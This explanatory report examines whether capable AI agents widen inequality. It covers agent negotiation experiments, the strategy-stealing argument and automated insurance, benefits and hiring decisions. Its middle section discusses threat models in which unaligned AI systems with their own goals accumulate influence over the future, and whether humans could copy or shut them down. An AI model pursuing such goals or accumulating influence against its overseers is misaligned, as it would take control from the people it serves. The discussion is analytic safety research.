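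The agents' results varied at least as much as those of people who haggled over the same car themselves. The personal characteristics of the people they represented explained about 17 per cent of the variation. Gender and personality both mattered, even though the agents had no information about either. The wording of the instructions, converted into numbers that represent its meaning, explained 63 per cent. Better models made little difference. Imas and colleagues call the ability to get an agent to pursue one's goals "machine fluency", and suggest it could become a new source of inequality.

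Project Deal seems to contradict this. Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, but this did not significantly affect whether their items sold, the prices those items sold for, or what the participants paid as buyers. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but they had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, which explained almost all of the difference.

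The two findings are compatible, because toughness is only one part of an instruction. A written strategy can also cover what to offer first and when to walk away. Toughness may not even be an advantage. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which agents instructed by entrants held over 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents did better on every main measure, although dominant ones were particularly good at claiming a larger share. Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse.

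Project Deal also differed in that Claude interviewed people to get instructions for their agents, so they did not need to know how to write a negotiating strategy. If that is why instructions mattered so little, an agent that asks its user the right questions could remove much of the disadvantage of being bad at using AI. Nobody has tested this directly by having the same people both write their own instructions and be interviewed.

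Users may also do better if they stay involved. In the experiments by Pan and colleagues, agents whose simulated user answered questions and approved the deal got payouts 13.7 per cent higher on average than agents that had only written instructions. The gain was about half as large when the user took part only at the start, and there was none when the user just told the agent to decide. The benefit was largest in simple haggling over a price and absent in two games about dividing several kinds of goods. If this is also true of human users, people who have time to supervise an agent will get more out of it than people who don't.

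### From an office market to an economy

Anthropic's participants were volunteers at an AI company who were trading with colleagues. One asked for a friendly agent because he didn't want people at work to think of him as a haggler. A firm that bargains with thousands of strangers would not have that worry, and could spend heavily on improving its agent or on tricking the other side's agent into revealing its limit. But people usually look at a large contract before they sign it, and Anthropic's participants could not review their deals beforehand. So the gap in a real market might be larger or smaller than 12 per cent.

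Competition limits how much a weak agent can lose. If another shop sells the same chair for $22, a buyer whose agent checks that shop will never pay more than $22, however badly the agent haggles. But more options do not always help a weak agent. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated markets in which consumers' agents dealt with many competing businesses. The agents tended to take the first offer, which gave fast responses a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better ones. They also did worse as the number of options grew.

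Trading rules can reduce the advantage of having a more skilled agent. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that classical market design, including auctions, was built for this kind of problem. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, a buyer who values the item at $30 does best by bidding $30, which any agent can do. Most shops don't haggle, though they may use a customer's personal data to set the posted price. The risk from weak agents is therefore greatest for things people do negotiate, such as rent, pay, used cars and building work.

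Even a small percentage loss can be more than a better agent costs. If a weak agent loses its user 2 per cent, someone who negotiates $12,000 of spending a year loses $240, the price of a year's subscription at $20 a month. At Project Deal's 12 per cent, $2,000 of spending is enough to lose that much. Small losses could also add up over the years. But the subscription helps less if the other side upgrades too, since the negotiated price may return to roughly where it started while both sides pay for better agents. That money isn't all wasted, because better agents also capture more of the possible gain. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, flagship models captured 98.9 per cent of it and the weakest tier captured 91.0 per cent.

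A weak agent may still be better than none for people who have no one else to represent them. Mainly the wealthy now have lawyers and brokers, as Pattison, Boulos and colleagues note in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026). Even GPT-3.5 got its user 3 per cent off the retail price when it bargained against a much stronger seller. That is a gain for anyone who would otherwise have paid full price, unless sellers raise their list prices because they expect everyone to haggle.

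Weak agents may also become good enough for most uses if the gains from better models taper off, as Sharp and colleagues suggest. Two findings support this: loss-making contracts have nearly disappeared in newer models, and Imas and colleagues found that better models made little difference. But Haiku 4.5 closed many sensible deals, and its users still got worse prices than people with Opus. In bargaining, whether an agent is good enough depends on the other side's agent, particularly when each side has to guess the other's limit. A stronger agent's advantage should therefore shrink fastest for standard goods whose costs and prices are public, and last longest in private negotiations such as those over pay.

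## Can people without capable AI copy those who have it?

People who keep losing to a better agent could try to copy it. If that worked, any group would keep about as much influence as its share of money, land and other resources, however clever its rivals were. The strategy-stealing argument from game theory gives conditions under which this is true. People without capable AI fail one of them because, although they may own plenty and know what their rivals are doing, they get less influence out of each dollar. A group that starts with a large majority of the resources can survive a wide gap of this kind, but a group that starts with half or less cannot.

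### From a board game to a share of the future

The argument comes from Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons, each trying to join their own two sides with an unbroken chain. The game can't end in a draw, because only a complete chain can block the other player's. In 1949 the mathematician John Nash proved that the first player can always win. Cut the Knot's *Hex Can't End in a Draw* explains the proof. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could put a stone anywhere, ignore it, and follow that same strategy as if they were second. The extra stone does no harm, and if the strategy calls for the hexagon it is on, the first player puts another stone somewhere else. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible. So the second player has no such strategy, and since there are no draws, the first player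 must have one.

As the online mathematics encyclopedia MathWorld points out, Nash's argument is only an existence proof, so it doesn't show where the first player should play. It also works only if both players have the same moves available and an extra stone never hurts. Chess doesn't meet the second condition, because in some positions every possible move makes the player's position worse.

Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, proved a related result about groups in *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In a unit-sum game, the players divide a total of 1. The game is symmetric if any two players who swap actions also swap shares. Taylor showed that in a symmetric game, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for any whole number k above 1, can get at least (k − 1)/k of the total on average if it knows the other side's strategy. If k is 100, for example, a coalition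 of 99 per cent of the players can get at least 99 per cent of the total on average.

To do so, the coalition splits into 99 teams, each as large as the rival, and every team independently follows the rival's strategy. In a symmetric game, teams of the same size with the same strategy get the same average share, so the rival ends up with 1 per cent. The guarantee is weaker for smaller majorities. A coalition with 66 per cent of the players can't form two teams of the rival's size, so it is sure of only half. A commenter on Taylor's proof found games in which a coalition of almost two thirds can't get more than half.

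A minority has no such guarantee. Suppose five people each pick a number from 1 to 100, and those who pick the most popular number share a prize. Three of them secretly agree on a random number. The other two can match it only by luck, so together they can expect less than 1 per cent of the prize.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano applied Taylor's result to AI in 2019. He imagined that AI systems with goals of their own control 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99 per cent. If the humans divide into 99 groups, and each gains influence as effectively as the AI, they should end up with 99 per cent of the influence over the future. The strategy-stealing assumption is that, for any strategy the AI could use, a group of humans of similar size has an equivalent that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if people can decide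 later how to use it, as they can with money. Christiano wanted it to be flexible because people don't yet know what they will want in the long run.

The assumption is only that an equally good strategy exists. Its name is misleading, since nobody has to steal or even imitate anything. The assumption is most convincing for making money, because an aligned AI could run the same business as an unaligned one and pay the profits into a different account. Christiano considered it a plausible default but had no clean argument to prove it, and he listed eleven ways it could fail.

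### Putting people in place of the unaligned AI

Now suppose the 1 per cent belongs to people with capable, obedient AI, and the other 99 per cent to people without it. This is the more relevant case if alignment works. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes how influence could then flow to a fairly small number of capital owners, business executives and government officials. It also asks why the few dozen people who run the leading companies and states would compete so hard that they disempowered themselves.

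The majority can still divide into 99 groups of the right size, but without capable AI those groups can't copy a rival whose strategy is to have thousands of AI agents read, write and negotiate. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* distinguishes between failing to understand a strategy and being unable to carry it out. Its example is a hedge fund with $1 million that loses $100,000 to a competitor. The fund could divide the remaining $900,000 among nine smaller funds and have each of them do what the competitor does. This fails if the competitor keeps its methods secret, or if the methods are known but depend on machine learning and the nine funds have no competent engineers.

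For people without capable AI, using good tactics is probably a bigger problem than learning them. A tenant can know all the tactics a good agent uses to negotiate, which are no great secret, and still have no agent that will use them reliably through three weeks of emails.

Detailed enough knowledge can make up for a lack of skill. A hedge fund that had its competitor's source code and data could run the program without understanding it. Open-weight models similarly let people run AI without understanding how it works, although running a thousand copies still takes a lot of computing power.

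Christiano's exchange with Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, shows how much the argument depends on having a good AI. Dai objected in 2019 that an unaligned AI could follow a strategy that humans can't observe or understand. Christiano replied that the humans' own AI wouldn't need to observe that strategy, because it could use the same procedure to find one of its own. Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman program. A human player may realise that the program is getting the better position, but can do nothing about it except hand over every move to another program. Christiano's reply doesn't help people who lack such a program, though it may be good enough for those who have one.

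### What a gap in efficiency costs

The size of the loss can be calculated by assuming that influence is divided in proportion to resources multiplied by efficiency. If a group holds a share r of all resources and is e times as efficient as its rival at turning them into influence, its share of influence is re / (re + 1 − r). A group with 99 per cent of the resources and a tenth of its rival's efficiency gets 0.099 / (0.099 + 0.01), or about 91 per cent of the influence.

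| Influence per unit of resources, relative to the rival | Share of influence with 99% of resources | With 90% | With 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 99% | 90% | 50% |
| 12 per cent less | 99% | 89% | 47% |
| Half | 98% | 82% | 33% |
| A tenth | 91% | 47% | 9% |
| A hundredth | 50% | 8% | 1% |

A 12 per cent gap in efficiency, about the size of the price difference in Anthropic's office market, hardly matters to a group that owns nearly everything. A group with 99 per cent of the resources keeps most of the influence unless its efficiency falls below a ninety-ninth of its rival's. With 90 per cent of the resources, the threshold is a ninth. A group with exactly half falls into the minority at the slightest disadvantage.

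So a lot depends on how much people without capable AI own. They could be 99 per cent of the population and hold much less than 99 per cent of the wealth. If they held half the wealth and used it a tenth as efficiently as their rivals, they would be left with 9 per cent of the influence.

People without capable AI could realistically be a hundredth as efficient at some kinds of work. In the building dispute priced earlier, OpenAI's strongest public model cost $30, while a lawyer who spent ten hours on it at $300 an hour would cost $3,000. The lawyer may well do a better job, though, and much influence, such as voting, has little to do with reading and writing. A group with 99 per cent of the resources would have about 74 per cent of the influence on average if it were a hundredth as efficient at the work that half of all decisions depended on, and AI made no difference to the other half.

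Nobody has measured e for a whole society, and influence isn't always divided in proportion to effort. A lawsuit or an auction usually has one winner, so a side that is slightly worse every time could lose far more often than the table implies. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* predicts that a cheap personal agent would lose to a corporate one with plenty of computing power, but says this is uncertain because there is no good theory of how differences in cognitive power affect the outcome. The research group ACS began studying this by having various AI systems bargain with each other, but cut the work to almost nothing for lack of money.

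The table also shows only one round. A side that gains influence may be able to use it to gain more, so the shares could keep moving.

### Christiano's other failure modes

Christiano thought the assumption was most likely to fail because of alignment. If people can build clever AI but can't get it to work for them, building it is a good strategy only for someone who shares its goals. People face a similar problem with obedient AI if their only agent obeys someone else. For example, a tenant can't copy the landlord's strategy with an agent that works for the letting platform.

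The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, a co-author of Claude's constitution, argued in a 2025 talk that people whose own labour was no longer worth anything could still get what they wanted if capable AI worked for them. Parents who hire a security guard to protect their children don't need to be strong themselves, because the guard does the work for the purpose they choose. People without such AI would have to compete using their own labour, which Carlsmith expects to be hopeless in the long run for almost every kind of work.

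People also need to spend money on rent and food, which leaves less to spend on influence. This falls under Christiano's last failure mode, that humans want many things besides influence. Suppose a group without capable AI spends 95 per cent of its income on living costs, while its rival spends 50 per cent. The group has 5 cents left from each dollar and the rival has 50, which has the same effect as a tenfold gap in efficiency. If the group also gets a tenth as much influence from each dollar it has left, the combined gap is a hundredfold. Even with 99 per cent of all income, the group would then have only about half of the influence.

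Christiano argued that if humans care less than an AI does about the long term, the AI may gain a one-time advantage, but the basic dynamics do not change. Dai replied that a one-time loss could still be large. Poorer people may lose ground repeatedly, because they have to pay for necessities such as rent every month. This problem would shrink if AI made necessities so cheap that they took up little of anyone's income, though housing may be an exception.

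Two of the eleven failure modes involve persuasion. In the first, an AI does whatever its user wants, so an opponent can redirect it by changing the user's mind. In the second, some values are easier to promote than others, so people with a simple message have a strategy that people with a subtle one cannot copy. Christiano thought the second mattered more, because it could make a difference before AI becomes powerful. In either case, people without capable AI are more vulnerable. A company can test a thousand versions of a letter that asks tenants to give up a right, and the tenants have nothing to help them see through the version that works. They could refuse to read letters from strangers, but few people will isolate themselves to avoid manipulation. Owners of capable AI can also be persuaded, but their AI can warn them.

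Threats may be impossible to copy. In Christiano's example, 99 per cent of agents have one set of values and 1 per cent have another. The 1 per cent threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, and the majority has no equivalent threat. He was unsure how serious this problem was but could imagine it being a big one. In a milder, everyday case, a firm can threaten to leave a town unless it gets lower taxes, and the town can't make the same threat. AI would make the firm's threat more credible if the firm no longer needed the town's workers.

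A majority also has to organise itself. In Taylor's proof, it is enough for each of the 99 teams to be as coordinated internally as the rival is, and the majority as a whole does not need to be better coordinated than the rival. But if the rival is a single company, every team has to act like a company. Resources scattered among millions of households are not organised that way, and people who want different things have more to argue about than a small group with one simple aim. Corporations and states have an advantage because they are already organised.

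The rest of the list matters less for this question. It includes changes in values between generations, institutions that pursue their own aims, the fragility of the human body, and some speculation about simulations. Another item is recklessness, since people who don't mind a risk can use strategies that careful people won't. For instance, an owner who lets agents sign contracts unchecked saves the hours that a careful owner spends reading them. Carlsmith adds moral limits, because someone who refuses to lie can't copy a strategy that depends on lying.

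Christiano still concluded that the assumption was mostly true. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the essay, found the same list persuasive evidence that it was mostly false. Both were considering humans who might have aligned AI of their own. For people who have none, the assumption fails because of the first item on the list, though it is unclear how much influence they would lose as a result.

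### When both sides can lose

Dai's more basic objection is that Taylor's theorem requires a fixed total, which real conflicts, including races to develop technology, rarely have because the parties can destroy what they are fighting over. He illustrates this with a game between two players, A and B, who value the possible outcomes differently.

| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
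| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A moves first and can press a button, pass or surrender. Pressing the button gives A a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance that both players lose. If A passes, B has the same three options, and pressing the button gives B the 60 per cent chance of winning. If B passes too, each has an even chance of winning.

On B's turn, pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B and passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so B would press. A can foresee this. For A, pressing is worth 1.8, passing only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and surrendering 2, so A surrenders and B wins everything without pressing the button.

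Both players have the same options, but only B can make good use of them. A would rather see B win than risk disaster, and B doesn't feel the same way about A. A doesn't win by moving second either. A would then prefer to pass, which is worth 2.5, and B would press the button on the first turn because that is better for B than waiting.

Employees in a dispute that could bankrupt their firm may accept a bad settlement rather than risk their jobs, while an owner with other investments can gamble on holding out. Better AI would not necessarily get the employees a better settlement, since their problem is caution rather than a lack of skill.

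Christiano had already accepted part of this objection, since his original list included threats and recklessness. In his discussion with Dai, he also agreed that people who wanted a barren universe would have an advantage over everyone else. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied to the objection more directly. He argued that once alignment is almost completely solved, the situation is close to unit-sum for people who care mostly about resources in the distant future, with a few notable exceptions.

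Dai doubts this too, because rivals could burn much of what they own in a race to get more. In his model, two parties each own half of a galaxy and compete for a second galaxy, which they divide in proportion to the resources each burns. If a party burns c and its rival burns d, it ends up with 0.5 − c + c/(c + d). When each burns 0.25, half of what it has, neither can do better by burning a different amount. Each finishes with three quarters of a galaxy, but they could have had a whole one each if they had split the new galaxy evenly without burning anything.

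However, this model describes waste rather than lost influence, since the two parties finish equal. Carlsmith thinks people too often confuse these problems. When a race hurts everyone in it, everyone has a reason to agree to stop. If a landlord and a tenant both keep buying better agents and the rent stays the same, both would gain from a spending limit. But if only the landlord has a better agent and the rent goes up, the landlord has no reason to accept a limit.

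### What a majority can do instead

Christiano notes that a majority can copy a minority but not the other way round. For example, people can gain influence by working mainly with others who share their values, but this works better the more of them there are, so a group with 1 per cent of the population can't copy a majority that does it. People without capable AI could therefore have an advantage wherever the size of a group matters, even if they own little.

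Some tactics are hard for anyone to copy, such as clever use of a parliament's obscure rules. Christiano suggests that a group may still be able to respond if it keeps the option of setting up a different parliamentary system. People who can't match a lobbyist's AI agents at drafting amendments might still be able to vote for rules that make those amendments less useful.

A majority doesn't have to copy its rival if it can stop or restrain it. In Christiano's scenario, humans with 99 per cent of the resources could do better than 99 per cent by coordinating to shut down the unaligned AI. A city full of tenants could cap rents or ban certain tactics, and would have no reason to shut down every landlord's agent. In the efficiency formula, only the ratio between the two sides matters, so a rule that makes the rival's AI a tenth as effective helps as much as making one's own side ten times as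 effective, and may take far fewer resources.

The majority has to act in time, though. A critic of Christiano's argument compares it to a duel in which a gunfighter plans to copy his opponent, but learns that the opponent's strategy is to shoot first only after he has been shot. A gradual loss of influence leaves more time to respond, but people may also take longer to notice it. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require some limits on competition, but worries that whoever is powerful enough to enforce them could also use that power for tyranny, or to stop others from growing and experimenting.

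## What happens when insurers, employers and agencies decide by algorithm?

Insurers, employers and public agencies often make decisions without bargaining, leaving people to accept or contest them. Software lets an institution refuse someone with nearly no effort, while contesting a refusal still takes a person hours of work and some skill. Few people do it, so many wrong refusals stand. AI that writes appeals could make contesting easy too, but the evidence on how rarely people appeal is much better than the evidence on how much AI helps them win.

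### Why wrong refusals stand

An automated decision system is software that makes or largely determines a decision about a person. Suppose an insurer pays a nurse $30 to review each claim. It will pay most $20 claims without review, because a review costs more than it could save. If software can review each claim for 10 cents, the insurer can question every claim.

The customer's costs don't fall in the same way. To appeal, they have to find out why the insurer refused the claim, collect medical records, write a letter and meet a deadline. If this takes four hours and they value their time at $25 an hour, an appeal costs them $100. A $500 claim is then worth appealing only if the chance of winning is above 20 per cent, and an $80 claim isn't worth appealing even if they are certain to win. Many people also underestimate their chances, or don't know that they can appeal.

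Suppose the insurer refuses 1,000 claims of $500 each, and 300 of the refusals are wrong. If 12 per cent of the wrongly refused customers appeal and all of them win, the insurer corrects 36 mistakes and keeps the $132,000 it owes on the other 264. Having a nurse check all 1,000 refusals would cost $30,000, and if she caught every mistake, the insurer would also have to pay the $132,000. Unless customers leave or a regulator intervenes, it has no financial reason to check. The mistakes can persist even if nobody at the company intends them.

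### How often people appeal

American health insurance has the best data. Many insurers require prior authorisation, meaning a doctor must get their approval before treating a patient. The figures below come from three 2026 reports by KFF, a health policy research organisation: *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* and *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*. Medicare is the federal programme for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, and Medicare Advantage is its privately run version. Medicaid covers people with low incomes, and marketplace plans are for people who buy their own insurance.

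| Type of request | Refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorisation, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorisation, 2025 | 12% | Not reported | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, prior authorisation, 2025 | 14% | Not reported | 47% |
| Marketplace plans, prior authorisation, 2025 | 18% | Not reported | 43% |
| Marketplace plans, claims after treatment, 2024 | 19% | Under 1% | 34% |
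| Traditional Medicare, prior authorisation, 2022 | 27.6% | 6.4% | 28.7% |

The 2025 figures cover non-urgent requests to the largest insurers, so the two Medicare Advantage rows don't show a trend. The row for claims after treatment covers only providers in the insurer's network.

Of every 1,000 refusals in Medicare Advantage in 2024, patients or their doctors appealed about 115 and won about 93, at least in part. If they had appealed the other 885 and won at the same rate, about 714 more would have been overturned, at least in part. The number could be far smaller if people appealed only when they had a strong case. KFF also points out that some successful appeals may have supplied paperwork missing from the original request, in which case the insurer's first decision was reasonable.

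In the marketplaces, by contrast, insurers upheld 66 per cent of the refusals that customers appealed, but customers appealed only about 263,000 of some 85 million refused claims. Appeal rules may explain part of the difference from Medicare Advantage. When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. In the other two markets, the patient has to ask for an independent review. Government inspectors have suggested that the automatic review makes Medicare Advantage insurers look harder at the first appeal, according to KFF. Many patients elsewhere would not know to ask for one. In a 2023 survey, only 40 per cent of insured adults believed they had a legal right to take an appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

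These figures don't separate decisions made with AI from those made without it, and they don't show that AI has led to a surge in refusals. Medicare Advantage insurers refused 7.4 per cent of requests in 2022, 6.4 per cent in 2023 and 7.7 per cent in 2024. Comparisons between companies can also mislead. UnitedHealth refused 12.8 per cent of requests in 2024 and its rival Elevance 4.2 per cent, but Elevance required three times as many requests per member, so both refused about 13 requests per 100 members. Automation probably also makes responses faster, since the median response to a non-urgent request in 2025 took about a day, when the rules allowed two weeks.

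### The case against UnitedHealth

UnitedHealth, one of the two largest Medicare Advantage insurers, is defending the best-known lawsuit over automated refusals. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. In November 2023, patients and the families of patients who had died sued the company, alleging that it used the program to deny care their plans covered. UnitedHealth says the program doesn't make coverage decisions. A spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* called it a guide for telling families and caregivers what help a patient may need.

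The staff's freedom to depart from that guide therefore matters a great deal. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the news outlet STAT reported that managers had set a goal of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the program's projection. On a projected stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours. If the report is accurate, employees made the decisions but had almost no room to disagree with the software.

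A Senate investigation, cited in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This is suggestive, but it doesn't establish that the extra refusals were wrong or separate the effect of nH Predict from that of naviHealth's staff and policies.

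Federal law displaced several of the patients' claims. The patients can still argue breach of contract, because the plan documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions. The court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how the program works, what it was meant to achieve and how the company's AI review board supervised it. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the program's data, rules, source code or underlying medical guidelines.

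The patients' lawyers also argue in the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that every member overpaid, because a plan that replaces doctors' judgment with software is worth less than the one the company sold. Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the case should be ready for trial in December 2027, four years after it began. Patients can get a much faster decision through Medicare's ordinary appeals, but those settle one refusal at a time and don't examine the software.

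### Michigan's fraud software and Medicare's AI pilot

Michigan is one of the few places that later checked its automated decisions. In 2013 the state's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that compared claimants' records with their employers' and treated discrepancies as possible fraud. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. Anyone who didn't answer within ten days could be found guilty of fraud by default, without any employee reviewing the case. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and seized wages and tax refunds. When it later reviewed 22,427 of these fully automated findings, it concluded that 93 per cent were wrong. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people whose money it had taken.

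MiDAS was simple rule-based software, and a modern language model might well have correctly identified many of the discrepancies as innocent. But people would still have missed letters sent to accounts they no longer used. Michigan's procedure put the whole burden of correcting a mistake on the claimant, and better software reduces the number of mistakes without removing that burden.

Before January 2026, doctors in traditional Medicare rarely needed approval in advance. Since then, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, has required it for 13 services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The government chose services it considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. Private companies review the requests with the help of AI, and a human clinician has to review every refusal.

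The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim (Hanson, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*). They lose the payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. Low scores for accuracy and speed also reduce their pay, but only by 5 to 10 per cent, according to about 1,000 pages of government records that the digital-rights group EFF obtained through a lawsuit (Cohen 2026, *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*).

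A contractor therefore makes money from a wrong refusal unless someone contests it. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), a provider can appeal only after performing the service and submitting a claim, so a clinic that wants to appeal must first treat the patient and risk not being paid. It can instead resubmit the request with better documentation, which is safer but adds delay and paperwork.

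Two of the companies refused over 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved, according to EFF. One request went unanswered for 83 days, although the companies are supposed to respond within three days. The failure in Ohio didn't hurt patients. The state's contractor, Innovaccer, told the government before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve everything automatically until it was.

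Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, gets an injection for back pain every three months. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that Curry drove two and a half hours to his clinic, learned that he now needed approval, and had to make the trip again about a month later. The clinic then asked him to come a third time to fill in a form about how he felt, and he didn't go.

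Researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota compared health records from the six states with trends elsewhere. In the first half of 2026, patients in the pilot states got 15 per cent fewer steroid injections than expected, and nearly 20 per cent fewer of the other services studied (Brown University School of Public Health, *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services*, 2026). The difference was smaller in the second three months than in the first. The researchers don't know whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Some of the drop may come from doctors who didn't think requesting authorization was worth the trouble, and these cases wouldn't appear in statistics on refusals or appeals.

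WISeR may not last. The Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against taking up a repeal, but a House committee had approved a bill that would cut off the programme's money. The law that currently funds it expires on 11 December 2026.

### Job applicants have nothing to appeal

A rejected job applicant usually gets no reason and has no procedure for contesting the decision. In *Mobley v. Workday*, applicants are trying to challenge the software itself, a hiring platform that Workday sells to many large employers. Derek Mobley and four other people over 40 say they applied for hundreds of jobs through it and that employers rejected them almost every time without an interview. Mobley received one rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

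In May 2025 a federal judge let the plaintiffs pursue an age discrimination claim against Workday on behalf of others. The group covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations", according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*. Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join, their lawyers at Wiggins Childs announced in *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026). The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminates. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes the standard at this stage as low. Workday can ask the court to break up the group once both sides have exchanged evidence.

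Workday argued that its tools could affect applicants differently between employers, for instance because a tool may train itself on each employer's workforce. The judge didn't consider this a reason to handle the claims separately. She held that using the system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants was a "unified policy", as reported in Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025).

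The disagreement matters beyond this lawsuit. Suppose an applicant has a 10 per cent chance of an interview at each of ten employers. If the employers judge independently, the chance of at least one interview is 65 per cent. If all ten rely on one score from the same software, it could be as low as 10 per cent, because an applicant rejected by one employer could be rejected by all of them. The effect shrinks as the tools adapt more to each employer.

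Applicants have also lost some help from the government. The federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law supported Mobley earlier in the case. But in April 2025, President Trump ordered it to stop relying on disparate impact, the legal theory that a practice can be discriminatory if it disadvantages a group, even unintentionally. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that the agency also deleted its guidance on assessing hiring software. Applicants can still use the theory in private lawsuits, but they now depend more on lawyers willing to take such cases.

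Language models may add a bias towards their own writing. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, had models choose between résumés written by people and versions written by a model, while controlling for the quality of the content. The models consistently preferred their own writing to that of people or other models. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. If 10 in 100 applicants who wrote their own résumés were shortlisted, about 12 to 16 in 100 of those who used the employer's model would be.

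Money hardly affects this disadvantage, since a free chatbot can write a résumé. But an applicant would still have to know which model the employer uses, and most employers don't tell them. Employers can also reduce the bias, and simple changes that made it harder for a model to recognise its own writing cut it by more than half. The results come from simulations with models from 2025 or earlier, and it is unclear how many employers let a language model choose between applicants unaided. Applicants will also lose the advantage over one another as more of them use AI, though employers may then learn less about a person from a polished application.

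### AI for the person who was refused

In the insurance example, an appeal cost $100 of the customer's time. If AI cuts the work from four hours to half an hour, the cost falls to $12.50. A $500 claim is then worth appealing if the chance of winning is at least 2.5 per cent, and even the $80 claim is worth appealing if the chance is above 16 per cent. Someone who doesn't know the rules gains the most, because a chatbot can also tell them that they have a right to appeal and what the insurer needs to see.

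AI is good enough in many cases to help people contest these decisions. In a Stanford study cited by Frazier (2026) in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, law professors preferred the AI's answers to difficult legal questions over a fellow professor's 75 per cent of the time. Frazier nevertheless expects AI to favour the better-off side in disputes. He imagines a restaurant owner whose insurer uses AI to refuse her claim, and whose own free chatbot stops after five exchanges. ChatGPT now offers unlimited free text chats, so she could at least write a letter disputing the refusal. She would be worse off in a long dispute with many documents, where she would need an AI agent to do the work.

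There is less evidence on whether using AI gets people better results. In *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models*, Shin, Kim and Shin analysed more than a million complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau about banks and other financial firms. Complaints that seemed to be written with AI were more likely to get some relief, such as a refund. That could be partly because people who use AI are more persistent or have better cases, so the researchers also ran experiments. These supported the idea that clearer and more persuasive writing improves the outcome.

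Companies that write health insurance appeals with AI advertise high success rates. Claimable, one of them, has reported winning more than 80 per cent of its cases. That is close to the rate in Medicare Advantage, where 80.7 per cent of all appeals succeeded in 2024. A company can also raise its success rate by choosing which cases to take. The main benefit of such a service may be that people appeal at all, which a success rate doesn't measure.

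In court, bad AI writing can leave people worse off than if they had written a plain letter. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, has collected more than a thousand court decisions that deal with material invented by AI, usually citations of cases that don't exist. Many of the filings came from people without a lawyer. Judges have responded with warnings, fines and dismissals. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but those that remain are hard for a person without legal training to notice.

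Institutions may also fall behind on the additional appeals. DLA Piper recalls that when Medicare paid auditors a share of the money they recovered, the resulting refusals led to a large backlog of appeals, and warns that WISeR could do the same. A patient who has waited two years for treatment gains little by winning. Institutions could also use AI to answer the appeals. Both sides could then produce letters at almost no cost, and the outcome would depend on whoever sets the rules for the institution's AI. Or institutions could require steps that AI can't do for the patient. WISeR's rule that the clinic must treat first is already such a barrier, because even a good letter can't pay for the procedure.

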